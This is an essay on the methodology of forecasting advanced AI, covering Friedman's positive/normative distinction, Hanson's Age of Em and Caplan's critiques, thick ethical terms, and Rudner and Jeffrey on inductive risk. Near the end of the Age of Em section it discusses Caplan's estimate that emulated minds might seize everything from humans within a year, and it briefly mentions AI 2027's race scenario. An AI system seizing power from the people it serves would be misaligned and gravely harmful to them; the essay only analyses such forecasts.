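# Value-neutrality and realistic assumptions in forecasts of advanced AI

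## What do AI forecasters produce, and what are the two disputes about?

AI forecasters try to predict when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability, and what will then happen to economies, governments and people. Most have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions vary. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, uses the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across a wide range of domains.

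The field has two disputes. The first is over whether anyone can describe a future with advanced AI without also judging it. The second is over how much harm it does to start from unrealistic assumptions, since forecasts of advanced AI rest on premises that forecasters know are incomplete and sometimes know are false. Both disputes are older than AI forecasting. Economists were already arguing about them in 1953, when Milton Friedman took a firm position on each in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (reprinted 1966).

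### Four kinds of forecast

The simplest forecast is a dated probability, the chance that a stated event happens by a stated time. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median date for "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that outperform humans at every task, was 2047, so the respondents together gave roughly even odds of its arriving by then. The median had been 13 years later in the previous year's survey. For the full automation of labour, meaning the point at which machines could take over every occupation, whether or not employers had adopted them, the 2023 median was 2116, 69 years later than for the first milestone, although the two sound much alike. Sarma and colleagues report that even with the definition held fixed, changing how the question is framed can move the answer by ten to fifteen years.

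In a conditional forecast, the author describes what would happen if some premise held, without claiming that it will. The economist Robin Hanson is the best-known practitioner. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he supposes that the first human-level AI will consist of "ems", working computer emulations of particular human brains. He concludes that this would produce a crowded, very fast-growing economy in which ems do most of the work for wages that barely cover the cost of running them.

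Hanson's next project had the same form. In the 2015 funding proposal that accompanies George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, he offered to assume that human-level AI will come from the steady accumulation of ordinary software tools, with no single actor in control, and to work out the social consequences. Conditional forecasts can help people make decisions. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who knows only that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening can't tell much about whether a given policy would change that chance, but could learn more from separate forecasts for different policies. However, nobody can check a conditional forecast if its premise never comes true.

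A scenario is a detailed description of one possible future, with or without a probability attached. In 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI agents begin to automate AI research in 2027 and soon far surpass human abilities while the United States and China race each other. It has two endings, a "slowdown" and a "race", and draws on a set of numerical forecasts.

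The summary of *AI 2027* that Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, calls the scenario a "best guess". A best guess can still be unlikely to come true, as Lifland explained on a podcast, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He and his co-authors had to fill in many details that they themselves thought unlikely. For instance, they made themselves pick one specific set of goals for the AI systems, and Lifland recalled giving that choice a chance of perhaps 10 or 20 percent. A story with ten independent turns, each 80 percent likely, has only about an 11 percent chance of being entirely right, but it may still be likelier than any other story of equal detail. Hanson, too, puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast below one in a thousand, according to the interviewer in the Los Angeles Review of Books' *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*.

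The last kind of forecast is the output of a quantitative model, a number calculated from explicit inputs. Compute-centric models are the main AI example. Their builders project trends in processing power, hardware investment and the computing capacity used to train AI systems, then estimate when the total will be enough for AGI. As of early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, central estimates from such models fell in the 2030s. Readers can see which premises produced the result, replace one and rerun the calculation. They can't do that with an expert's hunch, though the result may look just like an expert's dated probability.

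In practice, forecasters mix these forms. *AI 2027* uses modelled dates to pace a story, and Hanson's conditional forecast is as detailed as most scenarios. The distinction still matters when judging criticism. Scenario writers already know that individual episodes are improbable, so a critic who points this out tells them nothing new, but the same objection to a model's central input could invalidate the model.

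### Positive and normative claims

The terms used in the dispute over values come from the economist John Neville Keynes, father of John Maynard Keynes. In an 1891 book that Friedman quotes at the start of the essay, Keynes distinguished a positive science, "a body of systematized knowledge concerning what is", from a normative science, which deals with what ought to be, and from an art, meaning a system of rules for reaching a given end.

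A positive claim is about what is, was or will be the case. A normative claim is about what is good or bad, or what ought to be done. "Positive" here does not mean optimistic or certain. "AI will do most paid work by 2040" is a positive claim even if it is false and the person making it dreads the prospect. "Governments ought to prevent that" is normative. "A tax on computing would delay it by two years" sounds like policy advice, but it is also positive, because it concerns only what the tax would do, not whether anyone should impose it.

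Friedman held that positive economics is "in principle independent of any particular ethical position or normative judgments". Its task is to predict the consequences of changes in circumstances, and economists should judge it by the precision and scope of those predictions and their agreement with experience. Normative economics depends on positive economics, because every policy recommendation rests on some prediction of what the policy will do. But the prediction alone never settles the recommendation, because two people can expect the same results from a law and disagree about whether those results are good. Sarma and colleagues similarly argue that a government official and a venture capitalist might accept identical AI forecasts and still act differently, because they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation differently.

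Friedman's example was the minimum wage. He thought supporters and opponents broadly agree that everyone should earn a living wage, but disagree about what a minimum wage law will do. Supporters predict that it will reduce poverty by raising the pay of the worst-paid workers, without an offsetting rise in the number of people out of work or in worse jobs. Opponents predict that job losses will more than cancel the gain, so that poverty increases. If that is what divides them, better economics could bring them to agree without either side changing its values. Friedman ventured that most disagreements over economic policy in the Western world, at least "among disinterested citizens", were of this kind.

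Seventy years of research have not produced the agreement Friedman expected. McKenzie (2025), in *Was Friedman Wrong about the Minimum Wage?*, reviews hundreds of studies and calls Friedman far too optimistic. McKenzie opposes minimum wages and thinks the evidence mostly supports the prediction of job losses, but the losses have been small. One early review found that a 10 percent rise in the minimum wage reduced teenage employment by 1 to 3 percent, and a well-known comparison of fast-food restaurants in New Jersey and Pennsylvania, by David Card and Alan Krueger, found no job losses. Supporters now argue that higher pay for the great majority who keep their jobs justifies the small losses, while opponents cite the same losses as harm.

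Some of this dispute is still about facts. McKenzie argues, for example, that employers recover the cost by cutting benefits and demanding harder work, which job counts do not measure. But some of it is about how to weigh one group's gain against another's loss, and more studies of employment will not settle that. The record is therefore evidence against Friedman's guess about where policy disputes come from, which he offered as a positive claim that evidence could confirm or refute. The distinction between positive and normative claims holds whether or not he guessed correctly, and we need it to explain what he got wrong.

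### Where values can enter a forecast

A "value-neutral" forecast can mean at least four things, so people arguing about value-neutrality are sometimes talking about different things.

They may be talking about the choice of topic. Hardly anyone claims neutrality here, since people forecast AGI because they think it matters. The philosopher Heather Douglas notes wide agreement that values play a part in the "external" side of science, which includes the choice of projects, limits on method such as protecting human subjects, and how people use the results.

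The wording of a finding can favor one side of a dispute. After California raised the minimum wage in large fast-food chains to $20 an hour in 2024, one study estimated that employment in the sector had fallen by 2.7 percent relative to the rest of the country, or 18,000 jobs. McKenzie observes that supporters of such laws quote the percentage, which seems small, and opponents quote the number of jobs, which seems large. Both figures are correct. Forecasters face a harder version of this problem with thick terms, which are words that both describe and evaluate. A forecaster who writes that future workers will be "enslaved" is describing their legal position and also condemning it.

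The serious disagreement is about how scientists weigh evidence. Douglas explains that "value-free science" refers to the internal stages of research, in which scientists decide what their evidence supports. At those stages, the ideal allows only epistemic values, which are values that serve knowledge, such as accuracy. A forecaster who raises a probability because a higher number would help a cause violates the ideal, even if they do it without noticing. Friedman thought the temptation to bend findings towards one's preconceptions was inevitable, for experts as much as for laymen. The ideal has many critics among philosophers. Elliott (2022), in *Values in Science*, reviews the arguments on both sides and concludes that scientists should give it up.

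Finally, someone has to decide whether to publish the forecast. *AI 2027* added a footnote, which a commenter quotes in *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, denying that it had mixed prediction with recommendation in the hope of a self-fulfilling prophecy. The footnote expresses the hope that the events depicted will not come to pass. That hope is a value judgement and a plausible reason for publishing, but it does not imply that the dates in the scenario are biased. A researcher who dreads mass unemployment may study it for that reason and publish the result as a warning, and still report exactly the probability that the evidence supports.

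A forecast is value-neutral in the demanding sense if its content and stated confidence do not depend on the forecaster's moral or political preferences. Those preferences may still determine its topic and whether it is shared.

### What makes an assumption unrealistic

The word "unrealistic" is just as ambiguous. In the broad sense, an unrealistic assumption is one that the user of a model knows to be false or incomplete as a description. This definition covers three different practices.

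All theories leave things out. Friedman imagined a "completely 'realistic'" theory of the wheat market, which would have to include each trader's eye colour and family size, and the soil chemistry of every farm. Such a theory would be useless. An AI forecaster who projects computing power with a model that doesn't include a possible war over Taiwan has also left something out. That omission may matter more than eye colour, but the forecaster has not made a false claim about the war.

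Idealising means setting some factor at a convenient extreme that it seldom or never reaches in reality. Galileo's law of falling bodies, another of Friedman's examples, assumes a vacuum. The philosopher Uskali Mäki explains in *Unrealistic assumptions and unnecessary confusions* that assuming zero air pressure and no forces other than gravity lets physicists isolate the effect of gravity. A forecaster who assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, instantly and without cost, is idealising in the same way.

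Assuming something false about what a theory relies on goes further than leaving something out. In the 1940s, economists argued over whether businessmen really set output and prices by comparing marginal cost with marginal revenue, the cost of one more unit and the income from selling it. Critics said that businessmen did not do this and could not if they tried. If the critics were right, the theory was wrong about its central actors, which is a different complaint from saying that it ignored their families. *AI 2027* comes close to this case in the goals it gives its AI systems. Its authors did not know that this assumption was false, but they thought it more likely wrong than right, and much of the plot depends on those goals.

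Nurmi's *The F-Twist and the Evaluation of Political Institutions* sets out a similar list, which the philosopher Ernest Nagel drew up in reply to Friedman. An assumption may be unrealistic because it is not exhaustive, because it is false, or because it describes an ideal type that matches nothing in the world. Nagel added that no assumption is ever exhaustive, so calling one unrealistic in that sense conveys no information. Mäki accuses Friedman of switching between these meanings. The wheat market example shows that every theory must leave things out, but it does not justify avoidable false claims about the few things a theory includes.

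### Why the two disputes belong together

The two questions are logically separate. A forecaster could keep all moral preferences out of the work and still insist on true premises, or could welcome false premises and write as an open advocate. The questions belong together because Friedman answered both in one essay, on similar grounds. He argued that economics can be neutral because the test of a theory is whether its predictions come true, which doesn't depend on what the theorist wants. He also argued that a theory's assumptions need not be realistic, because the same test decides whether they are good enough.

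All of this depends on predictions that someone can check, and AGI forecasters have few of those. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Friedman observed that when evidence about predictions is hard to get, people tend to turn to the assumptions, which they can inspect at once, and he considered this a mistake. But someone who has to act on a forecast decades before the date it predicts seems to have little else to inspect besides the forecaster's motives and record on nearer questions.

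Some AI forecasters nevertheless work in Friedman's spirit. In a 2015 proposal, Hanson divides research on AI into "positive analysis", which predicts likely outcomes, and "normative analysis", which recommends choices. He proposes a mostly positive analysis that assumes one path to AI, and describes his then forthcoming book, *The Age of Em*, in the same terms. In a passage of the book that the Future of Life Institute quotes, he gives a practical reason for describing first and judging later. He argues that a careful account of what is likely to happen if people do nothing, a "no-action baseline", can help them work out what they might do to change it.

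## Can a future be described without being judged?

*The Age of Em* is a good test case because Hanson tried to describe a whole civilisation without judging it, and chose one that many readers find horrible. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he was trying to be "positive and not normative", and that it wasn't his job to make anyone like or dislike the em world. But his critics found judgements in his vocabulary and in his choice of whom to write about.

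### The em economy

To make an em, engineers would scan a human brain closely enough to record its cells and their connections, then run a computer model that handles signals the same way. In Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson says this requires cheap computers, detailed scans, and models of every type of brain cell, all of which he expects within roughly a century. He compares this to writing an emulator to run an old program on a new computer, which doesn't require understanding how the program works. He therefore assumes that ems would think and behave like the people they came from, and that engineers could make only minor changes to their minds.

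An em is software, so anyone with the hardware can copy it or run it at a different speed. In his review of the book on Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, gives the example of a company that could fill a thousand programming jobs by making a thousand copies of one excellent programmer. With skilled labour in almost unlimited supply, wages fall towards the cost of renting the hardware that an em runs on. Hanson estimates that once ems copied from about 1,000 people are competing for jobs, and engineers have found 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, almost all wages will be within roughly a factor of four of that cost. He calls such wages "Malthusian", after Thomas Malthus, the economist who argued that population growth keeps most people near subsistence.

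Most of the wages go to about a thousand "clans", each made up of all the copies of one person. A typical em runs a thousand times faster than a human brain, lives mainly in virtual reality, and works perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. Ems do much of their work through "spurs", copies that are made at the start of a working day and end or retire when it is over. Factories can make workers as quickly as they make machines, so the economy doubles every month or so. The era lasts only a calendar year or two, but it feels like thousands of years to the ems.

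Biological humans can no longer earn wages. But they start out owning everything, and their investments grow with the em economy, so their total wealth rises fast even as their share of the world's wealth falls. Hanson hopes they will live like today's retirees, whom other people rarely rob or kill.

*The Age of Em* has pages on city cooling pipes, romance and swearing as well as economics. Seth Baum, who wrote the first academic review, called it "by far the most detailed description of the em world available", as Hanson reports in *Baum on Age of Em*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. Hanson is less confident than this detail might suggest. He expected his analysis to give useful insight into at least 30 percent of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10 percent overall.

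### Consequences, likelihood and value

Hanson separates three questions about this world: what would happen if cheap ems were the next great social change, how likely that is, and how good the resulting civilisation would be. In *Alexander on Age of Em*, his reply to Alexander on Overcoming Bias, he claims to be an expert on the first question and less of one on the other two.

In *My Questions For Bryan*, on Overcoming Bias, he also asked critics to ignore whether they found ems probable or appealing, and to judge his work by how many forecasts he had made and how well they matched what standard academic theories imply. He suggested they consider how he would rank among tenured social scientists given the same task.

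Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason University and the book's most persistent critic, put Hanson at the 20th percentile for accuracy. Caplan thought that nearly everything depended on which people employers would copy, which no standard theory covers. He expected them to copy docile, "robot-like" people. Hanson then challenged him to check five random pages, and Caplan judged 80 percent of the claims wrong. Hanson went through the details of Caplan's assessment in *Caplan Debate Status* on Overcoming Bias, counted 63 percent, and traced half of those to Caplan's view that ems would be robot-like. The two men disagree sharply about the moral worth of ems, but they could still argue about an error rate page by page and trace much of the difference to one factual assumption, which is some evidence that Hanson's separation of description from judgment works.

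Hanson argues for describing the em world before judging it because policy analysis needs a baseline without intervention. A government deciding whether to restrict the copying of ems, for example, needs to know what an em economy would look like without the restriction. In the passage quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016), he adds that his book only begins this policy analysis.

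Hanson leaves his own evaluation to a late chapter, *Choices*, where he asks whether the scenario is good or bad and says that the answer depends on the criteria. He cites a study in which people compared possible futures for 2050 and cared mostly about how warm and moral the inhabitants would be, and little about wealth, poverty or freedom. He concludes that the em world does well by that standard, and also by the utilitarian standard of how many creatures find their lives worth living. He also recommends policies, including faster research on models of brain cells, which would help bring ems about. The book therefore contains normative claims, but its forecast is still value-neutral if the earlier chapters hold up when a reader rejects his evaluation.

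### Caplan's objections to the language

Caplan's first objection, in a list of ten on Econlib, is that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind. Hanson writes in the introduction that other authors ask whether an em is conscious or still the same person, and that he will ask instead what sort of society ems would live in. But he calls ems people, tells readers that ems are their "descendants", and devotes almost the whole book to them. Caplan argues that an author who was really undecided would have given half the pages to biological humans. In a shorter assessment, Bet On It's *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, he puts the humans' share at about 2 percent.

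In *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answered that he used the ordinary words for people because he was applying the social sciences to ems. He said that writing "machines that act like humans" with a disclaimer every time would have made the book unreadable.

Most of Hanson's forecasts don't depend on whether emulations ("ems") are conscious. An em that reproduces a software engineer's behaviour will write the same code, make the same friends and cost the same to run whether or not it feels anything. But consciousness does affect how much the forecasts matter. Trillions of ems working long days for subsistence wages is probably the most important fact about the era if they are conscious, but only a fact about machinery if they aren't. Calling ems "people" encourages the reader to assume they are conscious without an argument for it.

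Lawrence D'Anna, a commenter on Caplan's post, saw nothing wrong with that. He wrote that Hanson is a materialist who took materialism as his starting point and worked out some implications. This is a fair defence of a conditional forecast, as long as readers know about the premise. But the premise doesn't follow from materialism alone, since a materialist can still doubt that a computer model of a brain would be conscious.

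Caplan also thought that some of Hanson's words made the future sound worse than it was. Hanson writes that our world has "marginalized" foragers and subsistence farmers and that humans will be in a similar position, with robots "dominating the world". Caplan replied that if foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90 percent of the industrial world's assets, nobody would call them marginalized, even if none of them ever ran a company. In his view, ems would dominate humans no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. Without the "lurid language", he wrote, the scenario is very bright for biological humans.

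Hanson said he had borrowed these words from people at his talks. They complained that humans would no longer be at the centre of the action, even when they understood that humans could own most of the em world for a while. In a reply to Hanson, Caplan called such worries silly and asked whether anyone should feel sorry for General Motors' majority shareholders because they don't assemble the cars.

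Caplan and these audiences could agree completely about who owns what and still disagree, as they do, about whether it is bad to be rich and unimportant. That is a normative question, but the word "marginalized" makes it look factual because it can mean lacking property, political power or importance. A forecaster who specifies which of the three they mean gives readers more information and lets them judge the outcome themselves.

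Caplan thought that in other places Hanson was trying to sell the em world. Hanson writes that near-subsistence wages may seem scary, so "it is worth remembering" that almost all animals, and almost all humans before the last few centuries, lived on the equivalent. Caplan asked whether a middle-class parent would be comforted to hear this about their own child. Hanson replied that saying a fact is worth remembering is not the same as telling people not to worry. Caplan called this a motte-and-bailey, a debating move in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one under attack, and later returns to the bold one.

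The historical claim is positive, and its truth does not depend on anyone's feelings about ems. But some evidence supports Caplan's view of Hanson's purpose. Near the end of the Los Angeles Review of Books interview, Hanson said he hoped to make readers think that the future he describes is "not as bad as you thought". That hope is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that readers' liking or disliking was no part of his job.

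### Are ems free workers or slaves?

Any verdict on the ems' world depends more on whether ems are free than on whether humans are marginal to it. Henry Farrell, a political scientist who reviewed Hanson's book for the Washington Monthly, could not find a consistent answer in it about whether ems are free. Hanson sometimes seemed to say that ems could discover that they were enslaved and refuse to cooperate, which would push the economy towards free labour, and sometimes that his main predictions hold either way. For an equally detailed picture of a world with enslaved ems, Farrell pointed to Hannu Rajaniemi's novels, in which owners reshape and break emulated minds and build vast hierarchies out of them.

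Hanson says that ems might be slaves, but he sees no good reason to expect that most would be. Most people in history were not slaves. With wages so close to the cost of keeping an em alive, an owner would gain little by not paying. Hanson also argued that threats of pain motivate people only in routine physical work, and that the best guide to ems is the few hundred most productive people alive today.

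Caplan answered that the research on motivation covers workers who are free to quit. Stalin's nuclear scientists were not, and they built a bomb quickly because they feared execution. He expected most humans to deny that ems were human, and the law to follow them, so nothing would restrain the owners. Hanson objected that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the people scanned would either have to trust the buyers to treat their ems decently or die against their will.

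Nearly all of this is positive argument. Even the claim that future humans will feel no moral concern for ems is a prediction about other people's values, and Caplan could make it whatever his own values were. A value judgement enters with the idea that slavery would make little difference to the forecast, because a factor can be unimportant only relative to some outcome, and the forecaster has to choose the outcome. Slavery may make little difference to the size of cities or the growth rate of the economy. But for an em, the difference between a low wage and an owner who can copy, alter or delete it at will is enormous. Hanson himself insisted on this difference in the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book about AI, where he wrote that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave".

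### Would work-focused ems have lives of value?

By Hanson's account, Alexander accepted nearly all his claims about what cheap ems would lead to. He disagreed about the value of the result, and pushed Hanson's assumptions further than Hanson had. Hanson allows that engineers could make small adjustments to em minds, and that some ems might choose to suppress their interest in sex. Alexander thought they would do so within minutes. He then imagined employers using the equivalent of stimulant drugs to keep their workers' attention from drifting, and controlling the reward centres in their brains. Such ems would never want to think about anything except the task in front of them.

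Alexander saw almost no interesting difference between that world and what he called the Ascended Economy, an idea he took from the writer Nick Land. In it, companies run by algorithms lend to and buy from one another, output keeps growing, and no humans are left to benefit. If ems in such a world were conscious, he wrote, "they're not doing anything interesting with the consciousness".

Hanson replied that Alexander seemed to find value only in leisure. He found this ironic because Alexander worked full time as a psychiatrist, also wrote long, careful essays, and was the sort of person employers in an em economy would want many copies of. He also doubted that employers would strip minds down so far. He argued that workers who take breaks get more done, that people whose minds wander notice hidden problems and opportunities, and that love and sex help people form useful relationships. Human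 habits evolved because they helped our ancestors compete, he reasoned, so adapting them would make more sense than discarding them. He offered no assurances about the long term.

Much of this is a factual disagreement about which minds would win a competition for jobs. If Hanson is right, the creatures that Alexander fears would be rare in the early em era. But Hanson's point about workaholics does not show that such creatures would have good lives. We can admire a busy psychiatrist who enjoys the work and could decide to stop, without admiring a mind that somebody has made incapable of wanting anything else.

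The problem could also arise without ems. Bayesian Investor notes that Bostrom had already described a "Disneyland without children", a future full of agents who lack whatever we value about humans, and that biological evolution could lead there, though more slowly, even if nobody ever uploaded a brain.

In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* reproduces, Hanson compares readers who are repelled by the em era to parents who are thinking of disowning a child. He says such parents should first study the child's life closely and ask whether the values the child has betrayed are really central to their own. He advises readers to look at the em era from the point of view of its typical residents and to listen to their criticisms of us.

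Alexander was unconvinced. He objected that the ems would be happy working all day because the economy had selected for people who are, and that the citizens of *Brave New World* are content too. He wondered whether a person could admit that their values were provincial and arbitrary and still defend them no matter what. Hanson accepts that a reader might study the em world and reject it anyway, and writes that in that case "I cannot confidently say you are wrong." His separation of questions requires this concession, because a value-neutral description can't by itself show that Alexander's verdict is mistaken.

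### The argument from thick terms

Caplan objects to particular words, which Hanson could have changed. Philosophers have developed a more general argument that would apply to any forecast about a society. It starts from thick terms, such as "enslaved" and "cruel". Calling an act cruel conveys both that someone caused suffering and that this was bad. "Wrong" is a thin term, because someone who hears that an act was wrong learns almost nothing about what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* traces the name "thick" to Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985).

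Hilary Putnam used the word "cruel" in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) to argue that facts and values are often too entangled for anyone to sort statements neatly into one kind or the other. A historian can write that a ruler was cruel and that the cruelty provoked a rebellion. The word then helps to explain an event, as a factual term would, while also condemning the ruler.

Applied to forecasting, the argument goes like this:

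1. Thick terms describe and evaluate at once.
2. An informative account of a future society needs thick terms, because readers want to know whether its members are free, exploited, secure or oppressed.
3. Nobody can remove the evaluation from a thick term and keep the whole description.
4. Anyone who uses a thick term in their own voice endorses the evaluation.
5. Therefore an informative account of a future society also evaluates it.

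The usual reply is to reject the third premise. On this view "cruel" has two parts, roughly "deliberately causes needless suffering" and "that is bad", and a forecaster can assert the first without the second. Even in this example the description is not fully separate from the judgement, because "needless" seems to be partly evaluative. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* classes theories that split concepts in this way as reductive.

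The best-known argument against separating the descriptive part of a word like "cruel" from the evaluative part is John McDowell's disentangling argument. If the two were separable, someone who didn't understand why people condemn cruelty could still learn which acts were cruel and classify new ones correctly. But a beating, a practical joke and a refusal to speak can all be cruel, and they have nothing obvious in common apart from the reason we object to them. McDowell therefore thought that such a person would not know how to classify new cases.

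If McDowell is right, a forecaster has to understand the values behind a word, but it doesn't follow that they have to share them. Williams thought that an outside observer could learn to follow a community's use of a thick concept by imaginatively taking up its point of view. An atheist historian can tell which remarks a medieval court would have called blasphemous. In the same way, a forecaster who places no value on leisure can predict which em working conditions today's readers would call oppressive. The forecaster can therefore avoid the fourth premise by reporting the evaluation as somebody else's, or by describing the conditions without using the word.

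### Rewriting one sentence

How much would a forecaster lose by doing that? Hanson warns early in the book that it violates a taboo, because it assumes that society will fail to prevent outcomes that many people find lamentable. His examples are "robots dominating the world, sidelining ordinary humans, and eliminating human abilities to earn wages". A neutral version might be:

> Ems greatly outnumber biological humans and do almost all the work. Biological humans cannot earn wages. They own most of the world's capital at first, and although their share then falls, the total value of what they own rises.

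The clause about wages hardly needed to change. "Dominating" was harder to reword because it could refer to numbers, work, wealth or political power, and my three other sentences don't cover political power.

The neutral version doesn't specify who makes the laws. The original seems to imply that ems do, while Caplan inferred from the pattern of ownership that humans would stay in charge. The neutral version is better on this point because it exposes a question that the word "dominating" had obscured.

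The rewording drops the loss of standing that "sidelining" conveys. A forecaster could restore it with another positive claim, that many people alive today would feel such a change as a loss. Hanson does something similar in the original when he says that many find these outcomes lamentable. The main drawback is length, since four sentences have replaced part of one. Few people would finish a book written this way, which was Hanson's point about readability.

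The rewrite isn't perfectly neutral either. It reads like good news because it ends on rising wealth. If it ended with the sentence about wages, the same facts would read like a warning. The choice of verb matters too, since saying that ems "work" treats them as workers, while saying that they "operate" would treat them as equipment. No ordinary verb leaves open which they are, so the forecaster has to say explicitly that the question is open.

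### Whose lives should a forecast describe?

Careful wording can't settle how many pages each group should get. Caplan thought Hanson's allocation revealed his values, and tried to establish what they were. In Econlib's *On a 0-10 scale, 0 being hell, 10 being paradise* (2016), he asked Hanson to rate the present world, the age of em, and an age of em that ended in human extinction within a year.

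Hanson repeated that he was an "expert on facts, not on values", but then gave ratings. He gave a 2 to a future in which humans continue without AI until they die out naturally, a 5 to one that reaches the em stage, and a 4.9 to one that reaches it but in which biological humans go extinct a year later. Caplan, who thought extinction would be the worst thing that had ever happened, wrote in Econlib's *Robin’s answers to my three questions* (2016) that the book's lack of interest in mankind now made perfect sense. Hanson protested in the comments that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 is a huge harm if the total value of the future is huge, as he believes it is.

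The ratings may well explain why Hanson wrote about ems, but they don't show that anything he wrote about ems is false. He had also offered another explanation, that "very little happens to biological humans during the em era". This is partly right, since Caplan's question about how many children people would have barely arises in an era of a year or two. But Caplan also asked what sudden riches would do to people's happiness, politics and religion. An economy that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Even if the human share of wealth fell to a hundredth of its starting level, humans would end the year about 40 times richer, which is a large change. Hanson's synopsis gives a better reason for saying little about humans, that their outcomes are harder to predict because they are marginal to the em world.

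No way of dividing the book's pages between humans and ems is neutral, including Caplan's even split. With a trillion ems and ten billion humans, an even split would give each human a hundred times as much space as each em. Equal space per head would leave humans with about 1 percent of the book, less than Caplan says they got. An author who was certain that ems felt nothing might give humans nearly all of it.

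Hanson defends his subject by comparing it with the industrial revolution. A farmer two centuries ago might have grieved that farming children would end up on the margins, or hoped that they would move to the city and succeed. A historian who writes about factories is not biased against farmers, and Hanson thinks we could likewise count ems among our descendants. The comparison is weak because a farmer's daughter who took a factory job was plainly the same person afterwards, while whether someone survives a scan that destroys their brain is one of the philosophical questions Hanson set aside.

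Choosing to write about ems is only a choice of subject as long as the claims about humans get enough scrutiny. Hanson's claim that it is "a reasonable hope" that ems will leave humans and their property alone may not have. Caplan pointed out that ems live through many generations in one human year. He calculated that if each generation had a 0.5 percent chance of seizing everything, the chance over a human year would be around 40 percent. The figure assumes about a hundred generations a year and an independent risk in each, and both assumptions are disputable.

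Hanson replied that he had offered a hope, not a guarantee, and could say little about what would follow the em era. But Caplan's calculation was about the first year, and he asked Hanson what was wrong with it. Hanson himself says the extinction of biological humans would be a huge harm, so its probability deserves a careful estimate even in a book about ems.

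## Does stating a probability already involve a value judgement?

Suppose Hanson had answered Caplan by putting the chance that ems would seize everything within a year at 5 percent. A bare probability contains no thick terms, so if any forecast can be value-neutral, this one should be. But since the 1950s some philosophers have argued that scientists can't state even a simple finding without judging how bad it would be to get it wrong.

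### Rudner's argument

These philosophers were attacking the ideal of value-free science. Douglas writes in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science* that the ideal's defenders hoped to keep science above the cultural conflicts of the 1930s and 1940s.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, thought the usual objections to the ideal were weak, because its defenders already admit that scientists choose their topics according to their values and have prejudices to resist. Rudner wanted an argument that would apply even to a scientist with no prejudices at all:

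1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. No evidence ever completely verifies a hypothesis.
3. So a scientist who accepts a hypothesis has to decide that the evidence for it is strong enough.
4. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad, morally, a mistake would be.
5. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Philosophers call the danger in the fourth step inductive risk, the risk of harm from accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one. Rudner argued that we want to be very sure before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but can be less careful before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether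 they had ever asked themselves the question in that form.

Statisticians routinely make the same kind of decision. A researcher who tests at the 5 percent level accepts that, when there is no effect, one test in twenty will seem to show one. The data do not determine the choice of 5 percent. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook saying there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels.

### How much confidence is enough?

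Rudner gave no formula for how strong the evidence must be, but one follows from the rule that the philosopher Richard Jeffrey used in his reply, *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). Jeffrey assumes that a rational person chooses the action with the best expected result, weighting each possible outcome by its probability.

Let p be the probability that a claim is true. Call the cost of acting on the claim when it is false C1, and the cost of failing to act when it is true C2. Getting it right costs nothing. The expected cost of acting is then (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of not acting is p × C2. Acting is the better choice when

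> (1 − p) × C1 < p × C2, or equivalently p > C1 / (C1 + C2).

The probability needed to justify acting depends only on the ratio of the loss from acting wrongly to the loss from wrongly holding back. Jeffrey imagined someone who is 80 percent confident that the ice on a lake will hold, and who would mind a soaking as much as they would enjoy skating. The two losses are equal, so the threshold is 50 percent and they should skate. In another of his examples, knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, so it makes sense to look even when the chance of finding any is one in a thousand.

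Suppose a forecast gives a 50 percent chance that, within ten years, machines will do all of a radiologist's work better and more cheaply than people. A medical student who hasn't picked a specialty loses little by avoiding radiology unnecessarily (a loss of 1, say) and much more by training for a job that disappears (a loss of 9). The student's threshold for avoiding radiology is therefore 1/(1 + 9), or 10 percent. For a hospital deciding whether to stop training radiologists, the losses are reversed, because stopping too soon leaves patients without doctors, while continuing unnecessarily wastes some training. Its threshold for stopping is 90 percent. The student should therefore choose another specialty and the hospital should keep training radiologists, even though both are interpreting the same forecast correctly.

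### Jeffrey's reply

Jeffrey used a similar conflict to attack Rudner's first premise. In his example, tests on a sample suggest that a batch of polio vaccine is free of active virus. A doctor wants to give the vaccine to children, and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, even though the hypothesis is the same in both cases. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all will therefore make the wrong decision for one of the two uses. Always applying the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys.

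Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report the probability of a hypothesis rather than accept or reject it, and leave the doctor and the vet to judge how bad each possible error would be. AI forecasters who publish probabilities attached to dates already follow this advice.

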